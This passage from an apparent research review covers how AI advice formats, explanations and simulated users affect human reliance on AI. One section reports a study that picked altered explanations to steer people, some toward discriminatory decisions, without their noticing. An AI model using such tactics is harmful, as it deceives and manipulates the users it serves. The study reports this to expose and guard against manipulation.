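A designer might also exaggerate the AI's probabilities to compensate for people's errors, for example by showing 100% whenever the AI's real figure was 75% or more. The researchers calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept taking the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what those figures meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the real probabilities.

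Seeing the AI's probability also made people work less. In Stage 2 they used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw it and 69% when they didn't, and they spent about 4 seconds less, out of 48, on each statement. Effort fell most when the AI was sure, as the effort explanation predicts. But the accuracy people could have reached from their own evidence alone fell by only an estimated 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated below 25%.

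### Replacing the AI with a stronger one

If V describes people and not a particular AI, a designer can reuse it when a better model arrives. Agarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and a random sample of 5,000 statements. They ran no new experiment with people. They combined the new model's probabilities with the curve from 2024:

| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
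|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the older model, giving people the final say on every statement was slightly more accurate than using the AI alone. With the newer one, it would lower accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, because people would overrule the AI in many cases where it was right. The best design would still leave about one statement in seven to people, but this would add only 0.4 points to accuracy. Most of those statements have probabilities near the cut-offs of 33% and 69%, where people are hardly more accurate than the AI.

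Even this small gain may be an overestimate. GPT-4o worked from memory while participants could search the web, so their evidence was mostly separate. A model that searches the web may read the same pages that people would find. When such a model has low confidence, people may also be unsure, and less accurate than the 2024 curve implies. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Some cases where people seem to have an advantage may therefore not be real errors by the AI.

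### Which designs the curve can cover

The experiment tested only one task, using politically neutral statements, and participants were paid to be accurate. Someone judging a claim about a politician they dislike may have motives other than accuracy.

Every message in the experiment was a plain number. The curve can predict the effect of changing which number people see or which cases they decide, but not the effect of adding an explanation, a friendly manner or a new layout. Small changes of that kind altered the results of the maze pilots. To test an explanation, a designer would have to measure a new curve with the explanation in place.

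Information flowed only from the AI to the person. A different system might collect the person's opinion first and let a program combine it with the AI's. The researchers estimated that an ideal program would reach 75.3% accuracy this way, compared with the 74.9% they observed with the best design, so asking people first would add very little on this task. It might add more where people hold evidence that could show a confident AI is wrong. The researchers also left out longer exchanges, in which a person and an AI could question each other.

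### When less detail helps

The stoplight worked about as well as the exact probability for fact-checkers. In an experiment with loan professionals, however, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found in *Calibrated Coarsening* that a simpler message improved decisions.

Suppose a loan officer approves applicants only when the AI estimates at least a 60% chance of repayment, although the best policy is to approve anyone above 50%. The officer will wrongly reject an applicant at 55% after seeing the exact figure. If the AI shows only "above 50%", the officer judges that applicant by the average for everyone above 50%, which might be 80%, and approves the loan.

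The 149 participants judged real past loan applications whose outcomes were known. Each worked without AI, with the AI's exact probability, and with a message saying whether it was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong had derived that the best threshold was roughly 50% and registered their prediction that 50% would do best.

| What the loan specialist saw | Correct decisions |
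|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The prediction was right. The advantage over the exact probability was 4 percentage points, or about 3 after adjusting for which applications people saw. The form of the message alone can't explain the advantage, because the other two thresholds used the same form and did no better than the exact probability.

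The two studies differ in what people could add to the AI's information. The loan specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, more often than people were with any design in the table, so the simpler message is useful only where a person has to make the final decision. Because the specialists and the AI shared so much evidence, Dreyfuss and Hoong reject the assumption that only x matters. They assume instead that stronger evidence of repayment always makes a person more likely to approve a loan.

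Agarwal and colleagues reconciled the results using their own data. People with no evidence of their own do best by following the AI, so the researchers plotted how often fact-checkers agreed with the AI at each probability. This curve was not convex, and the best design for it was a message with only two values, divided at about 52%. The choice between an exact probability and a simpler message may therefore depend on whether people have evidence of their own.

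### Advice for the cases where it changes a decision

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) starts from the decisions that a recommendation would change, whereas the two studies above start from the AI's probability. In its model, a person either complies with a recommendation or ignores it. A recommendation to hire an applicant changes the decision only if the person complies and would otherwise have rejected the applicant. The designer should therefore choose the advice that is best for those cases, even if it is wrong for others.

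They tested the idea in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant judged 25 invented applicants and knew which job each had applied for, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Participants knew that all engineering applicants were good. Sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

An algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible on its own recommended hiring type E, because at least half of all type E applicants were good. A "complementary" algorithm ignored the engineers, whom people would hire anyway. Most of the remaining type E applicants were bad, so it recommended rejecting type E. The two algorithms gave the same advice on the other four types.

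| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% |

Changing the recommendation for one of the five personality types raised accuracy by more than 5 points. It also produced complementary performance, since neither the algorithm alone nor a perfect reasoner who knew only the job could exceed 76%. A version that also withheld advice on types B and C would have been best for a perfect reasoner. But it scored 80.1%, no better than the simpler version, apparently because people decided inconsistently when they got no advice.

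McLaughlin and Spiess warn that people's reactions may depend on the whole pattern of recommendations and on how the designer explains it. This concern is broader than the one about shared evidence. If they are right, a curve or compliance rate measured under one algorithm may not hold under another.

Unlike most designers, they also knew exactly what participants knew, because they had invented the applicants. For designers who have only a record of unaided decisions and the right answers, they derived a more cautious rule. When wrongly hiring and wrongly rejecting someone are equally bad, the basic version recommends hiring a type of applicant if most of people's rejections of that type were mistakes, and rejecting a type if most of the hires were. Otherwise it gives no advice. On average this can't make decisions worse, provided that people are at least as likely to follow the advice when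 they would have been wrong on their own as when they would have been right, and that the algorithm's presence doesn't harm the decisions they make for themselves.

This caution can lead to a worse recommendation. Participants without advice rejected about a third of type E applicants, and 53% of those they rejected were good. The basic rule would therefore recommend hiring type E, as the less successful algorithm did. To find the better recommendation, the designer had to assume that people would ignore bad advice about engineers.

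## Choosing interventions with behaviour models and simulated people

Researchers would have to measure the response curve from the fact-checking experiment again for each new kind of explanation or wording. Two other methods might save some of that work. Researchers can fit a model to people's past decisions and use it to choose what to show them. They can also have a language model simulate the participants and compare its responses to different designs before recruiting anyone.

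### Explanations chosen for their effect

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how people respond to an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scores how strongly each fact counts for or against it. They collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: predicting income and reoffending, and spotting political bias and toxic language in short texts. The models correctly predicted 65% to 79% of held-out decisions.

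The researchers then used the models to select altered explanations that would push people towards a particular decision, without changing the AI's recommendations. In one test the target decisions were discriminatory, such as rating men as high earners and women as low earners. In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw these explanations decided less fairly, on at least one of two measures, than people who saw standard ones. The evidence was weaker for toxic language.

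In the other test, the researchers altered the explanations to steer people toward the answer most likely to be right, and people became more accurate in three tasks. The exception was again toxic language, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited the group with altered explanations after the groups with standard ones.

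People may have become more accurate without understanding the AI better. The target answers came from a method that combines the AI's answer with people's independent judgments, and this combination was generally more accurate than either source. The altered explanations therefore contained information that was missing from the AI's recommendation and that an explanation computed from the AI alone could not provide. A company could share the same information openly by showing the combined answer.

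Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence of this, but they show that a satisfaction survey would not reveal the manipulation.

An explanation is supposed to tell people what influenced the AI's answer. Even the helpful versions misled people about this, because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the reader. The data on how people use AI systems that lets a company help its users would also let someone else steer them. Li and Yin therefore want this data kept secure and users taught how to interpret explanations. An auditor with access to the AI could also recompute its explanations and compare them with what users saw.

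### Explanations timed by trust

*Adjust for Trust* tests a more open approach, in which the AI gives extra explanations when people report very low or very high trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases, answering each one alone and then again after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

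Doctors adopted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore tried matching the AI's explanations to the last trust rating. If the rating was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its prediction. If it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why the prediction might be wrong.

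When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. These experiments used a simulated AI. A further experiment on science questions used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group:

| | No extra explanations | Explanations timed by trust |
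|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice adopted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

People were randomly assigned to groups, but the explanations could affect which cases counted as low-trust. Once an explanation restores a mildly sceptical person's trust, that person stops contributing low-trust cases, and the remaining cases come from people who are harder to persuade. The comparison could then understate the benefit, though other patterns could overstate it. Comparing all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed avoids this problem. Accuracy also improved in nearly all of these comparisons, but by less, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement could be due to chance.

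Giving the same explanations in every case worked less well, and doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations. When trust was high, part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since a compulsory ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

The rule depends on people reporting their trust after every case, which few would do at work. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of each session instead, using five methods based on factors such as the AI's recent accuracy and stated confidence. On 30 new sessions, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51.

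They were also poor at identifying moments of low or high trust. No method scored above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of flagged moments that really were low-trust (or high-trust) with the share of such moments that the method flagged. A method would score 0.5 if half of its flags were right and it missed half of the moments it should have flagged. A system that used such a method would often give people reasons to doubt the AI when they already doubted it too much.

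### A behaviour model in a new experiment

A fitted model is more useful to a designer if it still works when the situation changes. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, using a coordination game with no advice. A person and an AI moved around a grid at the same time, without communicating. Each could reach either of two goals, a star or a triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same shape.

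The researchers told 190 people which goal to head for and trained a neural network to predict their next move. It correctly predicted 79% of moves by people who were not in its training data, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone took the shortest path. In a new experiment, 400 other people chose their own goals while playing with one of five AI partners, and the network correctly predicted 73.19% of their moves. The drop of about six percentage points is modest, given that the instructions and most of the partners had changed.

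Yu and colleagues also modelled what people would infer about the AI's goal from its moves. They assumed that people use Bayes' rule and expect the AI to move as a person would. An AI trained with this model scored higher with real people than one trained only to anticipate their moves, and higher than the other three designs.

Yet people were not good at the inference they are assumed to make in the model. When they watched ordinary AI players, they identified the goal only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. They did better when the researchers had trained the AI to make its goal easy to recognise. The successful partner may therefore have worked because its movements were clearer, whether or not people interpret movements by Bayes' rule.

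### Useful predictions and true causes

The same question arises for trust. *Adjust for Trust* treats extreme trust as a bias that clouds people's judgment:

AI's recent errors → low trust → rejection of good advice

But recent errors might lower people's trust and separately make them more careful about advice:

low trust ← AI's recent errors → rejection of good advice

In the second diagram, trust has no effect on reliance. A low trust rating would still show when people are about to reject good advice, so an explanation given then could help just as much. The rule's success fits both diagrams, and the difference would matter only to a designer who wanted to change reliance by raising trust.

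Even the claim that timing matters needs a stricter test. People who saw explanations constantly received more of them, and at different times, and may have stopped reading them. Researchers could pair each participant whose explanations are timed by trust ratings with another who gets the same number at random moments. If the first group did better, that would suggest that using trust ratings to time the explanations helped.

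Li and Yin's discriminatory test showed that the altered explanations changed decisions, but not why. Their model was a neural network with no terms for trust, effort or belief, so its success does not support any of the main theories of reliance over the others.

### Language models in place of participants

All of these models needed data from people who had already done the task. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so they might predict how people would respond to a new design without such data.

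Some evidence suggests that language models can predict the results of experiments on people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate participants responding to the same materials, then compared the average answers between conditions. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, which covers 119,330 participants.

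Memory of published results does not seem to explain the high correlation, because it was similarly high for unpublished studies. Anthis and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that the method did worse on field experiments and on how effects differ between groups, such as men and women. Both limits matter here because reliance is a behaviour and often differs between experts and novices.

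Training can improve the simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. Training brought their best model's predictions closer to people's answers, even in studies not included in its training data.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

A simulation can match people's answers closely but miss the effect of a design, and vice versa. Suppose people accept 60% of advice under one design and 64% under another. A simulation that predicts 62% for both is off by only two points each time, but shows no difference between the designs. One that predicts 40% and 44% gets the four-point difference exactly right, though each prediction is 20 points too low.

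Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing views and behaviour on climate change. The three language models were small ones, such as GPT-4o mini. The researchers compared them with two simple regression methods fitted to human data:

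| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on effects were twice as large as the regressions' errors. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased their errors on effects. Showing the models examples of similar people's answers reduced the error on individual answers, but increased the error on effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of behaviour, the error on effects grew from 8 points to 44.

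The largest errors were in behaviour rather than opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants. Among those simulated by GPT-4o mini, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt to reason from people's values and beliefs.

A similar error would be serious in a study of reliance. Reported trust usually correlates only weakly with what people do. A simulation in which the two correlated strongly could make a design that raises trust look effective at changing reliance.

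### Repeating a reliance experiment with simulated users

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance with a quiz game. Players saw a question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not its answer. If they relied on the AI, they gained points when it was right and lost points when it was wrong. They could instead look up the answer later, which scored nothing. The points did not affect their pay. Fifty people took part in each of three experiments.

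In the first experiment, greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the AI's warmth by 33% on average but raised reliance by less than 2%. The paper also reports that people rely 30% more on an AI they see as more competent, but this figure compares participants grouped by their own ratings, so it is not an effect of the greetings. In the second experiment, players relied on a moderately confident phrase about five percentage points more often when the AI usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain. The same phrase can therefore affect reliance differently in two systems, even if both are calibrated.

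The third experiment varied the subject of the questions, and players relied more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law, philosophy or religion. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated this third experiment with language models as the players. In their main method, the model chose between two options labelled A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to relying on the AI. The table gives some of the results for people, for the closest match (Mistral Small) and for the largest model:

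| Subject and wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, certain | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Law, certain | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| Mathematics, unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, unsure | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Across all 15 combinations of subject and wording, Mistral Small missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, while assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. If researchers repeated the experiment with another 50 people, chance alone would make the differences between subjects in the two experiments disagree by about 3.5 points.

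The models responded to wording in the same direction as people, but not strongly enough. Changing the wording from unsure to certain raised people's reliance by an average of 77 points, compared with 32 for Mistral Small. Giving the models varied personalities did not reliably make them more accurate. In a second method, where models gave a direct answer, it reduced the error in one model's overall rates from 37.8 points to 20.0, but increased the error in its differences between subjects from 10.3 points to 17.2.

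This test was hard to pass because the human differences between subjects were small, and only 8 of the 30 were clearly larger than chance would produce. Even a simulation given people's true rates would have missed the published differences by about 2.5 points. Wang and Hu also had to guess which wording had gone with which question, because Zhou and colleagues had not released those records. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Their results are a reason to distrust these models as stand-ins for people, but they do not prove that simulation cannot work.

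The simulation also suggested an experiment to try on people. In the original game, each subject had its own questions and an AI described as a specialist in that subject. Players might have relied on the AI more in mathematics because of the specialist or because of the questions. To separate these effects, Wang and Hu paired every question with every specialist in the simulation. Mistral Small was equally likely to rely on a mathematics specialist and a law specialist overall, but it relied on a confident specialist 13.3 points more when the specialism matched the question. It is not yet known whether people would do the same.

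### When the treatment changes the person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing what a simulated user sees can also change who that user is. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to play a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may play someone less active. The two coaches then get different users, although the researcher gave the model the same description.

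This happens because language models learn from records in which people choose their own circumstances. Athletes are more likely to have technical conversations about exercise, so a technical conversation is evidence that the speaker is an athlete:

technical coach ← athlete → satisfaction with the coach

Being an athlete is a confounder in those records. In a real experiment, random assignment removes the arrow on the left. In a simulated experiment, the model fills in missing details about the user based on the conversation, so the association remains. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such an experiment as an observational study.

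The problem can be written as a difference between two averages. In a real experiment,

average response to a design = sum over types of person of (share of that type × that type's response to the design)

In the simulation, the share of each type of user depends on the design. Suppose half of real users are enthusiasts, who accept 80% of an AI's advice, and half are sceptics, who accept 40%, whatever the AI's manner. Real users would then accept 60% of the advice from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. But suppose a warm conversation leads the model to simulate an enthusiast 70% of the time and a sceptic 30% of the time. Simulated users would accept (0.7 × 80) + (0.3 × 40) = 68% of the warm chatbot's advice, and the researcher would find an eight-percentage-point effect that does not exist, even with more simulated users.

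To detect this drift, the researchers ask simulated users about things that the treatment should not change, such as their race or citizenship. They then compare the answers in the two conditions:

drift = half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer

If 50% of users in one condition and 70% in the other say they belong to a particular party, and the rest say they do not, the drift is (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Small samples give a drift above zero by chance.

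The proposed remedy is to describe each simulated user in more detail. The researchers ask the simulated user further questions under both conditions, pick one of the resulting sets of answers at random, and add it to the description used in both conditions. They then repeat the experiment and measure the drift again.

They tried this on six language models in three settings. In one, simulated users answered a political survey question after reading a leading statement. In the other two, they discussed a book or a film with an AI that praised or criticised it, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models showed substantial drift in the first round.

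In the survey, the adjustment eventually reduced drift. With books and films, it worked for many models, including Gemma 4 31B in both settings, but had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the treatments changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them.

In the survey, answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome reduced the drift more than the details researchers most often put in such descriptions. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models. A study of reliance might include answers to questions about how the user has dealt with wrong advice from an AI before.

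The check can miss drift if its questions are unrelated to the traits that have changed. For some models discussing books, the answers about race and citizenship hardly differed between conditions while the estimated effect kept changing. Questions closer to the subject can falsely indicate drift, because the treatment itself may change the answers. Lin and colleagues did not compare their adjusted effects with results from real people. A stable estimate could still be wrong if the model misjudges how a fully described person would respond.

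Most of Wang and Hu's prompts did not describe the player, so the models could have simulated a different kind of person for each subject, but nobody has checked whether they did.

### Forecasting the effect directly

A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a human user. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models did well on psychologists' decision tasks but did not decide or learn as people do. A simulated user who makes excellent decisions would not show which design prevents overreliance. The same model might still predict people's mistakes if a researcher asked it to forecast the result instead of playing a participant. Forecasting also avoids the risk that a simulated person's identity will drift.

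Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models forecast effects that became public only after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 that would result from always forecasting zero. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that proved harder to predict.

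These forecasts beat the assumption of no effect, which the simulated quiz players failed to do. The two results are hard to compare because the models, method and subject differed, and Vivalt did not focus on reliance. The forecasts may also be too inaccurate for design work. For a yes-or-no decision on which people are evenly split, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points, and several of the fact-checking designs differed by less than that. A forecast might identify a design that is much better than the rest, but not the best of several similar ones.

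Researchers can also use a model's predictions to get more out of a small experiment with real people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider simulated participants unreliable as replacements and study ways of combining the two sources. A simple version is

estimated effect = predicted effect in a large group + (observed effect − predicted effect among the real participants)

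Suppose a model predicts that an explanation will raise correct decisions by 10 points in a large group of potential users. For the few hundred people in the experiment it predicts 9 points, but the real effect among them is 4. The estimate for the larger group is 10 + (4 − 9), or 5 points. The participants' results correct the model's exaggeration, and the predictions adjust for participants seeming slightly less responsive than the larger group. Using the predictions makes the estimate more precise only if they track real differences between people. Otherwise it can add noise. Van Loon and Kanopka work out when each version of the method improves precision, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.
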